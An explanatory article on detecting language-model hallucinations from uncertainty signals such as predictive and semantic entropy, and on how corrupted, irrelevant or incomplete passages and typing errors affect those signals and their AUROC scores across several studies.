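# Detecting language-model hallucinations from uncertainty when the input is degraded

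## Degraded inputs, hallucination, and what a detection score measures

A language model writes an answer one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities computed from all the text before it. In many applications, that text includes a passage for the model to work from, such as a search result or a page from a manual. Sometimes the passage is the wrong one, lacks the necessary information, or contains a mistake. The model will often answer anyway, as fluently as it would from a good passage. Hallucination detection means trying to flag such answers automatically. Many methods use the model's own uncertainty, on the reasoning that its probabilities should be more spread out when it is making something up than when the prompt contains the answer.

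A model might be asked "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" after being given one of three passages. The first is an encyclopedia paragraph about the novel that names George Eliot, and nearly any model will repeat the name. The second is an irrelevant paragraph about ocean tides. A model may still answer "George Eliot" from memory if *Middlemarch* appeared often enough in its training data, but a weaker one may make up an author. The third is the encyclopedia paragraph with every "George Eliot" changed to "Elizabeth Gaskell", a novelist of the same period. The model can copy the false name, and it has little reason to be uncertain because the passage answers the question clearly.

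In a small trial for *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, who the president of the United States was. The model named Joe Biden when given no context, and Oliver Trump when given a sentence claiming that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election. After a neutral prompt that named nobody, it replied that it did not know.

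### Two kinds of error and two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly sort hallucinations into factuality errors, which contradict the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the context or instructions that the model received. The two can pull in opposite directions. "Elizabeth Gaskell", after the altered paragraph, is perfectly faithful and false. "George Eliot", after the same paragraph, is true and unfaithful. A broad definition covers both: a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or that the supplied evidence does not support. (Zhou and colleagues prefer the word "confabulation" for fluent, ungrounded text that may differ from the truth only subtly.)

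The answer "George Eliot" after the paragraph on tides is an awkward case for the broad definition, because it is true but nothing in the prompt supports it. Experimenters usually mark answers against the dataset's reference answer, so they would count this one as correct. A law firm that wants every statement traced to a document in the file would count it as a failure.

The raw material for detection is the predictive distribution. A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary. At step *t* it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

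p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt and the *y*'s before *t* are the tokens already written. The predictive distribution is this whole list of probabilities. After "The author is", a model might give 0.92 to "George", 0.03 to "Mary" and scatter the rest over thousands of other tokens. An uncertainty signal is any number computed from such probabilities, from repeated samples of the answer or from the model's internal states, and meant to rise when the answer is unreliable.

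These are probabilities of words, not probabilities that an answer is true. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so a model that splits its probability evenly between "George" and "Mary" may be dividing it between two correct answers. The same split could also come from a model that has learned little about the book and is guessing between two Victorian names.

The usual terms for these two situations are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind that arises from limited, biased or incomplete training data, and contrasts it with aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness. In question answering, simpler terms are ignorance (epistemic) and ambiguity (aleatoric). More training on Victorian fiction would remove the ignorance but not the ambiguity, because both names would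 still be right.

Uncertainty caused by a degraded prompt is hard to classify as either irreducible or ignorance. Suppose a question is about a short story, but the prompt contains a different story. No amount of extra training data would tell the model what the missing story said, so the uncertainty looks irreducible. Yet restoring the story would remove the uncertainty, so it also looks like ignorance of something that belonged in the prompt. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) treat it as ignorance in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. Their method compares several fine-tuned versions of one model, and they tested it on corrupted passages because they expected bad evidence to make those versions disagree.

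### How experimenters degrade a prompt

Six public question sets recur in this work, and they differ a good deal in how much a question depends on its passage.

| Dataset | What it asks | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions in a running conversation about a passage, often a story | A few words |
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions, many about obscure people and things | A name or short phrase |
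| OpenBookQA | Elementary science, each question built on a stated science fact | One of four options |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions that take several steps of inference | One of four options |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article | A short phrase |
| Natural Questions | Questions that people typed into Google, paired with Wikipedia pages | A short phrase |

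The simplest way to degrade a prompt is to replace the passage and keep the question. Whether the question can still be answered depends on how much it relies on the original passage. Many CoQA questions make no sense without their story. Manchingal and colleagues give the example "Who was killed?", which they put to a model along with a mismatched passage about Lancelot. The model answered "Felix", a name with no support in either the original passage or the new one. A trivia question is much more likely to remain answerable, because the model may have memorized the answer. A general question like "Who was killed?" can also have an answer in a randomly chosen passage, since many stories contain a killing, and a model that gives this answer is being faithful to the passage in its prompt, even though that passage is the wrong one.

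Removing the passage altogether gives a closed-book test, which measures how well the model answers from memory with nothing to distract it. The difference in performance between this condition and the swapped-passage condition shows how much harm the irrelevant text does.

In OpenBookQA the evidence is a science fact rather than a story. An experimenter can replace it with an unrelated fact without changing the question or its four options, one of which is still correct. A model with some general science knowledge can work out the answer, and a model with none will guess correctly one time in four.

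Other designs leave the evidence intact and change the question or the answer options. If the experimenter swaps in a different question, the passage becomes irrelevant, although the model will be able to answer some of the new questions from memory. An experimenter who keeps the original question's reference answer will mark almost every reply wrong, including sensible replies to the new question. Randomising the answer options needs similar care. If the experimenter only shuffles the order of the four options, the question remains fully answerable and the test measures sensitivity to layout. If the options come from other questions, none of them is right and the only good response is to decline.

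The harshest way to degrade a passage is to rewrite it so that it answers the question with a plausible false claim, which is misleading context in the strict sense. Zhou and colleagues sampled 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT-4.1-mini rewrite the supporting passages with plausible but incorrect content. A model can then give the true answer from memory or the false one from the passage. A user who asked for a summary of the document would want the false one.

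Manchingal and colleagues built their main tests from 250 clean and 250 corrupted prompts for each pairing of a model with a dataset. In the first version of their paper, they describe the corruption as replacing or perturbing the passage while leaving the question intact. They explain that if they had also changed the task or injected hostile instructions, they could not have separated the effect of bad evidence from that of an unfamiliar task. They repeat the description almost word for word in a later version. They also concede in the first version that they used only one kind of corruption for each dataset and did not test missing, wrong and conflicting passages separately. Their design therefore cannot show whether a difference between their CoQA and OpenBookQA results comes from the questions, the answer format or the kind of corruption.

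### How to read an AUROC

Nearly all results in this field are reported as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted prompt has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three clean prompts have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and three corrupted prompts have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Pairing each corrupted prompt with each clean one gives nine pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the corrupted prompt has the higher score. The corrupted prompt at 0.2 scores higher than only the clean prompt at 0.1, which gives one pair. The corrupted prompts at 0.5 and 0.6 each score higher than all three clean prompts, which gives six more. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

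The name comes from another way to calculate the same number. Suppose a detector flags every prompt whose score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold is lowered step by step. At 0.45, the detector flags two of the three corrupted prompts and no clean ones. The third corrupted prompt scores 0.2, so the threshold has to drop below 0.2 to catch it, and by then the detector has also flagged two clean prompts. If the share of corrupted prompts flagged is plotted against the share of clean prompts flagged, the area under the resulting staircase is 4/9 + 3/9, again 7/9.

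An AUROC of 1 means that every corrupted prompt scores higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is what a random score would get. A value well below 0.5 means that clean prompts tend to score higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. Making clean prompts a hundred times more common than corrupted ones doesn't change it either, as long as each group keeps the same spread of scores. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing methods but a little risky as a guide to using one, because a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if corrupted passages are very rare.

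With 250 prompts on each side there are 62,500 pairs, but they provide less evidence than that many independent pairs would, because they reuse the same 500 prompts. For an AUROC near 0.80, the standard error is about 0.02 by the usual approximation. Different methods' scores on the same prompts tend to be correlated, so the uncertainty in a comparison between two methods is somewhat smaller, but a lead of one point is still weak evidence that one method is better. In the first version of their paper, Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that samples of this size leave wide confidence intervals, particularly at low false-alarm rates, and they postpone computing them.

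### Three things a score might be asked to do

An AUROC compares two groups, so its meaning depends on which groups are chosen. Corruption detection compares degraded prompts with intact ones, regardless of what the model answered, while error detection compares wrong answers with right ones, regardless of the state of the prompt. A published AUROC for "hallucination detection" can be either. In the first version of their paper, Manchingal and colleagues use that label for a comparison of corrupted with clean prompts. In the later version, they call this corrupted-context detection and run a separate test on the model's own wrong answers.

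Here are the six scores again, with two imaginary models that happen to produce the same scores and get different questions right.

| Prompt | Uncertainty score | Model A's answer | Model B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | right | right |
| Clean | 0.3 | right | right |
| Clean | 0.4 | wrong | right |
| Corrupted | 0.2 | right | wrong |
| Corrupted | 0.5 | wrong | right |
| Corrupted | 0.6 | wrong | wrong |

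For corruption detection, the last two columns are irrelevant, and the AUROC is 0.78 for both models. For error detection, Model A's AUROC is 1.0 because its three wrong answers have the three highest scores. Its score of 0.2 on a corrupted prompt lowered its AUROC for corruption detection, but a low score is appropriate here because the model answered correctly from memory. Model B gave a wrong answer with a score of 0.2, as can happen when a model copies a falsehood from its passage. The wrong answer has the higher score in only five of Model B's eight pairs of wrong and right answers, so its AUROC is 0.63.

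The third task is deciding whether to answer a question or decline it. Declining is called abstention. Suppose both models answer only when the score is below 0.35. Each then answers three of the six questions, which is a coverage of 50%. Model A gets all three right and Model B gets two right. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the answers, so it can't be used to choose the cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal, and on the system's purpose. For example, a quiz assistant should answer from memory when its passage is irrelevant, but a system that reports what is in a patient's file should not.

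Researchers test corruption detection partly because the labels are certain and need no annotation, since the experimenters corrupted the prompts themselves. Labels for wrong answers are less reliable. Manchingal and colleagues examined 40 CoQA prompts on which their system had grouped an answer that matched the reference with one that did not. In 31 of the 40, the mismatch arose because an acceptable answer was worded differently from the single reference string, such as "Five" where the reference was "5", or "in excess of 3,500" where it was "over 3,500". Zhou and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference. This handles paraphrase better but adds errors from the judge.

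The other reason is that a test of abstention needs some prompts on which the model should abstain, and ordinary benchmarks consist almost entirely of answerable questions. Swapping the passage creates such prompts. Manchingal and colleagues are fairly careful in describing this method, and in the later version they call corrupted context "a controlled proxy for the conditions under which a model hallucinates". How good a proxy it is depends on how often the model answers incorrectly when its passage is corrupted.

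### How often corrupted prompts lead to wrong answers

In the first version of their paper, Manchingal and colleagues compare six methods, including their own, on three open models of seven to nine billion parameters (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Corrupting the prompts sharply lowers accuracy for all six methods, from 72–85% to 2.4–12.7% on CoQA and from 52–69% to 2.3–11.5% on TriviaQA. Corrupted prompts and wrong answers almost coincide in these tests, so a detector of either can serve as a detector of the other.

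OpenBookQA holds up better, with accuracy of 14.2 to 40.0% under corruption against 79 to 92% on clean prompts. But the comparison has to account for chance, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, and four of the six methods fall below that. A model that was only guessing, without usable evidence, would score near 25%, so 14.2% suggests that something in the corrupted prompts steered the model towards particular wrong options, or that some of its replies weren't recognized as one of the four letters.

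The later version's results for TriviaQA are very different. In that version, Manchingal and colleagues report the accuracy of the ensemble's leading answer for each of the three models with the passage intact, with it corrupted and, on TriviaQA, with no passage.

| Dataset and model | Intact passage | Corrupted passage | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 14% | – |
| CoQA, Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 12% | – |
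| CoQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 13% | – |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 77% |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 66% | 76% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 56% | 56% |

The CoQA figures agree well enough with the first version, but TriviaQA accuracy under corruption has risen from at most 11.5% to at least 56%. The new TriviaQA figures are believable because, as the last column shows, the models answer 56 to 77% of the questions correctly with no passage. Most of their correct answers under corruption could therefore have come from memory. Llama and Gemma score ten points lower with the irrelevant passage than with no passage, while Qwen's accuracy does not drop.

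Accuracy on OpenBookQA also rose between the two versions. For this dataset, the later version reports accuracy only on the questions the system chose to answer, but multiplying that figure by the share of questions answered gives a minimum accuracy over all questions. With a corrupted passage, Llama answered 65.2% of the questions and got 89.0% of those right, which is 58% of all the questions even if every answer it withheld would have been wrong. The same calculation gives at least 62% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma. In the first version, the best of the six methods reached 40%.

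The two descriptions of the corruption match closely, so the change probably lies in details such as which passages served as replacements, how the prompts were worded and how the answers were marked. One hint is that clean accuracy on TriviaQA in the first version, 52 to 69%, is closer to the later closed-book figures than to the later figures with a passage. Whatever the explanation, the share of corrupted prompts that end in a wrong answer depends on the experimental set-up, so a figure from one study can't be assumed to hold in another that uses the same dataset.

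This share determines how much a corruption detector reveals about errors. A score that detects corruption perfectly but is otherwise random would be high on every corrupted prompt and low on every clean one, and within each group it would be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Suppose 100 clean prompts produce 85 right answers and 100 corrupted prompts produce 10, which is close to what Manchingal and colleagues report for their own method on CoQA in the first version. The 105 wrong answers and 95 right ones form 9,975 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 7,650 pairs, the wrong answer comes from a corrupted prompt and the right one from a clean prompt, so the score orders them all correctly. In 2,175 pairs, both answers come from the same group, and the score orders half of them correctly on average. In the remaining 150, the wrong answer comes from a clean prompt and the right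 one from a corrupted prompt, so the score orders them all incorrectly. The AUROC for error detection is (7,650 + 1,087.5) / 9,975, or 0.88, which would look excellent even though the score contains no information about errors beyond whether the prompt is corrupted.

In the later TriviaQA figures, Llama gives 86 right answers on the clean side and 67 on the corrupted side. With these figures, the same perfect recogniser of corruption has a lower score, 0.63.

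A detector can therefore have a high AUROC on pooled prompts even if it completely fails to tell right answers from wrong ones when the passage is corrupted. Neither corruption detection nor error detection on clean prompts alone ever compares two corrupted prompts. Error detection on a pool of clean and corrupted prompts rarely does. In the CoQA example, 900 of the 9,975 pairs, about 9%, compare a wrong answer with a right answer when both prompts are corrupted. Yet this is the comparison that matters to anyone whose search system often returns the wrong document and who wants to keep the answers the model still got right.

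Testing it requires a set of corrupted prompts that yields a reasonable number of correct answers. At the CoQA and TriviaQA rates in the first version, 250 corrupted prompts yield between 6 and 32 correct answers, and at the lower end of that range an AUROC would mean little. At the later TriviaQA rates, they yield at least 140 correct answers and more than 80 wrong ones, which is enough for a usable test.

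## Signals from a single model's probabilities

The uncertainty signals that take the least compute need only one model and one prompt. Predictive entropy and maximum probability come from the probabilities the model computes as it answers. Semantic entropy takes more compute because the model has to answer the same question several times.

### Predictive entropy and maximum probability

Predictive entropy measures how spread out one predictive distribution is:

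H(p) = −Σ p(*v*) log p(*v*)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model completing the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", with a probability of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90. If "raise" had 0.9 and the other two had 0.05 each, the entropy would be 0.39. It would be zero if "raise" had all the probability.

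Maximum probability is the probability of the most likely token. Subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score, which is 0.4 in the bank example. This score does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If "raise" has probability 0.6 and one other token has 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If forty other tokens share the 0.4 equally, the entropy rises to 2.15, but the maximum-probability score is still 0.4.

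The difference seems to matter little in practice. In the first version of their paper, Manchingal and colleagues used both signals to detect corruption on eight combinations of model and dataset, and the signals' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.02.

Both signals are measured at the first token of the answer. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is one letter, but it can miss much of the uncertainty when the answer is a name. A model that considers George Eliot and George Sand equally likely will put nearly all its probability on "George", so the uncertainty appears only at the next token.

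The alternative is to score the whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but this penalises longer answers. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81 and ten give 0.35, even though the model's confidence was the same at every step. Researchers correct for this by taking the *n*th root of the product for an answer of *n* tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases. Perplexity is one divided by that figure, here 1.11, and it rises as the text becomes less predictable to the model.

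Some papers use "predictive entropy" for a score over whole answers. For instance, *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) defines it as the average of −log P(*r* | *x*) over several sampled answers *r*. Whole-answer entropy and first-token entropy are different measurements, even when two papers use the same questions.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy over tokens also rises when a model has several ways to write the same answer. Manchingal and colleagues give a CoQA example in which the passage describes families preparing special holiday meals for Diwali and the question is "What do they make for the event?" One fine-tuned copy of Llama assigned a probability of 0.67 to "Special" as the first token and 0.25 to "special". Those two capitalizations alone contribute 0.6 to the entropy, about as much as a 70–30 split between two different answers.

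Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring the spread over meanings. The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A program then groups the answers that mean the same thing and takes the entropy of the groups:

Hₛ = −Σ p(*c*) log p(*c*)

where p(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a model names the author of *Middlemarch* ten times and produces "George Eliot" five times, "Mary Ann Evans" three times and "Elizabeth Gaskell" twice. As three separate strings, these answers have an entropy of 1.03. Grouping the first two names leaves eight answers against two, and the entropy falls to 0.50.

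Grouping the answers by meaning is the hard part. One method uses a language model trained to judge entailment and groups two answers only if each implies the other. Another turns each answer into a vector (an embedding) and groups answers whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity. Either method may put "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" in different groups, even though both names refer to the same person.

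The embedding method also needs a threshold. On 500 CoQA prompts, Manchingal and colleagues found an average of 1.46 groups per prompt with a threshold of 0.5 and 3.22 with a threshold of 0.8. At 0.5, 66% of prompts had a group that mixed an answer matching the reference with one that didn't, compared with 31% at 0.8. Option letters are especially awkward because the embeddings of two different letters can have a similarity of 0.7 or more, so a low threshold could treat "A" and "B" as the same answer.

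The last step in computing semantic entropy also varies. Soudani and colleagues' formula averages −log p(*c*) over the groups without weighting them by size. An 8–2 split then scores 0.92 and a 5–5 split scores 0.69, so the even split counts as less uncertain. The weighted formula reverses this order, giving 0.50 and 0.69.

Semantic entropy is a fairly good error detector when the prompt is not degraded. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four question sets with two Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B, drawing ten answers per question. Its average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 for each model. Length-normalised entropy, which is computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning, averaged between 0.62 and 0.66, and fell to 0.47 on one set of biomedical questions. A version of semantic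 entropy that counts answers instead of using their probabilities had an average AUROC within 0.003 of the full version's. These are older models, but semantic entropy did better than length-normalised entropy on all three.

### What a sharp distribution leaves out

All these signals depend on the shape of the model's probabilities, and different causes can produce the same shape. A model might give 0.92 to a single name after any of the three *Middlemarch* passages, whether it copied the name from the true passage, remembered it despite the passage about tides, or copied it from the altered passage. If the remaining probability is spread the same way each time, the entropy is identical.

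A model's output probabilities don't separately represent how much evidence it had, partly because softmax keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 8, 5 and 5 produce the probabilities 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and so do logits of 3, 0 and 0. The probabilities also have to add up to one, however much or little evidence the model has. It doesn't follow that raw logits measure the amount of evidence.

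Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they come from the same distribution. If a model gives a false answer a probability of 0.99, there is an 85% chance that sixteen samples will all contain that answer, in which case the semantic entropy is zero. Pesaranghader and Li say that entropy measures "fail completely" on such high-confidence hallucinations. They propose checking calibration by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on labelled questions. This can show that a model is overconfident in general, but not which of its confident answers are false.

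*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) found that correct answers taken from a retrieved passage can also have high entropy, so a detector that relies on entropy could wrongly flag them. According to the paper, induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text, support the correct answer and lower the entropy, but they also seem to activate "entropy neurons" that raise it again. The proposed remedy adjusts the entropy using an estimate of how active the induction heads are. This adds some information that the probabilities lack about whether the model was copying from its context.

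### Error detection and corruption detection on the same model

In the later version of their paper, Manchingal and colleagues tested the predictive entropy of Gemma-2-9B, without fine-tuning, on both tasks. For error detection, they used only intact prompts.

| Dataset | Error detection | Corruption detection |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.786 | 0.739 |
| TriviaQA with its passage | 0.850 | 0.568 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.866 | 0.538 |
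| ARC-Challenge | 0.762 | 0.472 |

Entropy detects errors reasonably well on all four datasets, but it detects corruption only on CoQA. On OpenBookQA, its score is the highest of the four for detecting errors and nearly the lowest for detecting corruption. So a signal that detects errors well on clean questions may not detect a corrupted passage.

However, even an ideal error detector can score low on corruption detection. Suppose a detector gives every wrong answer a higher score than every right one and is otherwise random. Given one corrupted and one clean prompt, it orders them correctly if only the corrupted one led to a wrong answer, incorrectly if only the clean one did, and by chance otherwise. Its AUROC for corruption detection is therefore 0.5 plus half the fall in accuracy. When accuracy falls from 83% to 66%, as it did for Gemma on TriviaQA, the ideal detector scores 0.585, barely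 above Gemma's actual 0.568.

The next table makes the same comparison for all three models. The accuracy figures come from the ensemble's leading answers, so the ideal values are only approximate for a single model.

| Dataset and model | Fall in accuracy | Ideal error detector | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Gemma | 66 points | 0.830 | 0.739 |
| CoQA, Llama | 61 points | 0.805 | 0.669 |
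| CoQA, Qwen | 61 points | 0.805 | 0.557 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 17 points | 0.585 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 19 points | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 20 points | 0.600 | 0.528 |

The worst result is Qwen's on CoQA, where corruption turned most of the right answers into wrong ones but barely changed the model's entropy. Llama's result on TriviaQA is the exception, because its entropy separated corrupted from clean prompts better than an ideal error detector would. Entropy must often have been higher on corrupted prompts that Llama could still answer correctly, so a system that abstained whenever entropy was high would lose some of those answers.

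The result on ARC-Challenge is harder to explain away. The dataset has no supporting passages, so Manchingal and colleagues corrupted it by replacing each question with a different one and keeping the original answer options. Usually none of the options then fits the question, so Gemma's entropy over the option letters should have risen. Instead it was 0.472, if anything slightly lower than on the original questions.

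Semantic entropy had mixed results on corrupted passages. In the first version of the paper, Manchingal and colleagues drew sixteen answers per prompt and grouped them both by embedding and by entailment. These are the AUROCs for detecting corruption, alongside those for predictive entropy from the same version.

| Dataset and model | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy, embeddings | Semantic entropy, entailment |
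|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Gemma | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.776 |
| CoQA, Llama | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.694 |
| CoQA, Qwen | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.676 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.620 | 0.700 | 0.638 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.537 | 0.647 | 0.627 |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma | 0.936 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| OpenBookQA, Llama | 0.886 | 0.828 | 0.806 |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen | 0.896 | 0.779 | 0.743 |

Grouping answers by entailment beat grouping them by embeddings by seven to ten points on CoQA, but embeddings did better on TriviaQA. On OpenBookQA, both did worse than plain predictive entropy. This makes sense because the model already computes a probability for each option letter, and sampling sixteen letters gives only a rough estimate of those probabilities.

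The choice of grouping still mattered in the later version. On TriviaQA with Llama, semantic entropy with entailment scored above 0.844, well ahead of predictive entropy at 0.717. With Qwen, neither form of semantic entropy got above 0.80 on CoQA or TriviaQA. The Llama figure is also far above the 0.595 of an ideal error detector, so the score must have risen on many corrupted prompts that the model could still answer. (Semantic entropy has a further problem as a basis for abstention, because many prompts have exactly the same score.)

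### The OpenBookQA reversal

Predictive entropy appeared to detect corruption very well on OpenBookQA in the first version of the paper, with an AUROC of 0.936 for Gemma. In the later version, the same signal scored 0.538 with the same model and dataset. The drop of 0.40 is far too large to be chance. Manchingal and colleagues changed how they fine-tuned their adapters between the two versions, but that can't explain the drop because this score comes from the base model, which has no adapters.

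The CoQA results changed little. Predictive entropy went from 0.716 to 0.739 for Gemma, from 0.637 to 0.669 for Llama and from 0.551 to 0.557 for Qwen. Whatever caused the change on OpenBookQA therefore didn't affect every dataset equally.

One possible cause is the corruption, which did far more damage in the first version, although both versions describe it in nearly the same words. In the first version, the base models' average accuracy fell from 91% to 19%. In the later version, the ensembles still answered at least 58 to 68% of the corrupted questions correctly. The later version also used the same 500 questions with and without corruption, whereas the first used 250 clean and 250 corrupted prompts.

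Accuracy of 19% is worse than guessing, so the first procedure probably disturbed more than the science fact, perhaps the options or the layout of the prompt. By the rule above, an ideal error detector would score about 0.86 given the first version's fall in accuracy, and at most 0.66 for Gemma in the later version.

But milder corruption doesn't always lower AUROC. On TriviaQA, accuracy under corruption also rose sharply between the versions, and Llama's AUROC increased from 0.620 to 0.717.

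The other possible cause is the prompt format. In the later version, the base model and the fine-tuned ones receive the same chat template, the standard layout that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In the first version, Manchingal and colleagues attribute the base models' poor calibration on ARC-Challenge to measuring confidence on free-form text, where most of the probability went to descriptive prose instead of option letters. If the same happened on OpenBookQA, the entropy would have reflected how the model would phrase its reply as well as which option it favoured. However, the base models' average calibration error was 26 to 81% on ARC-Challenge and 15% on OpenBookQA, so any format problem was probably smaller on OpenBookQA.

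Neither version of the paper reports a run that combines the old corruption with the new format, or the new corruption with the old format, so the reported results can't separate the two causes. The 0.936 figure describes one experimental set-up rather than Gemma or OpenBookQA in general, since a set-up with almost the same written description gave a result close to chance.

### Irrelevant and incomplete retrieved passages

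In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages and adds them to the prompt. Soudani and colleagues tested uncertainty scores with several ordinary search systems, one designed to return irrelevant documents, and one that always put the right document first. The scores behaved inconsistently and mostly became less useful once the prompt contained retrieved text.

To work out why, they wrote down five rules for how uncertainty should change when a passage is added to a question.

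| Model's answer after adding the passage | What the passage does | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports the answer | Fall |
| Stays the same | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| Changes | Supports the new answer and contradicts the old one | Fall |
| Changes | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |
| Stays the same | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same |

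Their example is a question about the name of Manchester United's stadium. If the model answers "Old Trafford" without help and gives the same answer after reading a passage that names Old Trafford, its uncertainty should fall. If it switches to "Wembley Stadium" despite that passage, its uncertainty should rise. Existing scores satisfied only two of the five rules and usually broke the other three.

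No score can both follow the rule about irrelevant passages and detect corruption. If a model correctly answers a trivia question from memory with or without an irrelevant passage, its uncertainty should be about the same both times under the rule, but it would have to rise with the passage for corruption to be detected. Soudani and colleagues want uncertainty to track whether the answer is correct, and by that standard Gemma's near-chance result on corrupted OpenBookQA prompts may partly reflect how a good score should behave.

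Their framework assumes the passage is factually correct, so it doesn't cover passages containing falsehoods. They also propose a correction that multiplies an existing score by a factor based on the rules, and report that it improves the AUROC overall. But without reference answers, their method relies on an entailment model and counts "neutral" as support. An irrelevant passage would then often count as support, which is a serious weakness if the search system often returns the wrong document.

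In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) studied cases where the retrieved text is relevant but incomplete. They first built a controlled test with four models of roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, using HotpotQA and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They had the model produce answers with one unsupported change, such as a different name, date or number, and compared them with faithful answers of similar length. Otherwise, a detector can score well from length alone. Perplexity separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of them.

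When the models received only the top-ranked passage and wrote their own answers, the AUROC for those answers fell far below 0.5 in two combinations, meaning that unsupported answers usually had lower perplexity than supported ones. Adding more passages restored the signal.

| Passages in the prompt | Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
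| 3 | 0.790 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 0.827 |

Ansari and Agrahari explain that when a model lacks the decisive fact, it can answer from memory, and that answer can be as predictable to the model as text copied from a passage. Flipping the score would not solve the problem, because the flipped score would fail as soon as the search system returned a second useful passage.

The two low figures need some caution because they are the most extreme results in the study and each is based on 100 answers. For Qwen, 93 of the 100 were unsupported, so the AUROC depends on how the seven supported answers ranked, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.40. Some of the "unsupported" answers may have been true answers from memory, and some were refusals that repeated a name from the question, which a user would be unlikely to call hallucinations.

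The controlled test may also overstate how well perplexity detects hallucinations. An answer with a planted error is partly text the model would not normally have written, so high perplexity is unsurprising. On 875 answers from RAGTruth, where people had marked hallucinations that models produced naturally, perplexity averaged only 0.584 across the four models, down from about 0.87 in the controlled test. A combined score that also used the distance between the answer's and passage's embeddings reached 0.643.

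### Typing errors and rewording

Damage to the question usually does less harm than a swapped passage. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models it tested, and that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open-weight models. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of six models on seven French-language datasets, heavy keyboard errors lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

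The French study also scored the models' probabilities with the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, and the negative log-likelihood is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but their probabilities sometimes worsened as much or more. Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy with heavy typing errors than with light ones, although its negative log-likelihood rose.

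That rise could be a good or bad sign for error detection. If a model's probability for the right answer drops from 0.9 to 0.6 because the question is harder to read, the negative log-likelihood rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model is only less confident and its answer is still right. The same average increase could come from a few confident errors. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to check whether the score still ranks wrong answers above right ones when the input is damaged. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) runs this check with typing errors. It changes one or two characters at random in 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and then measures how well each uncertainty score picks out the answers to reject.

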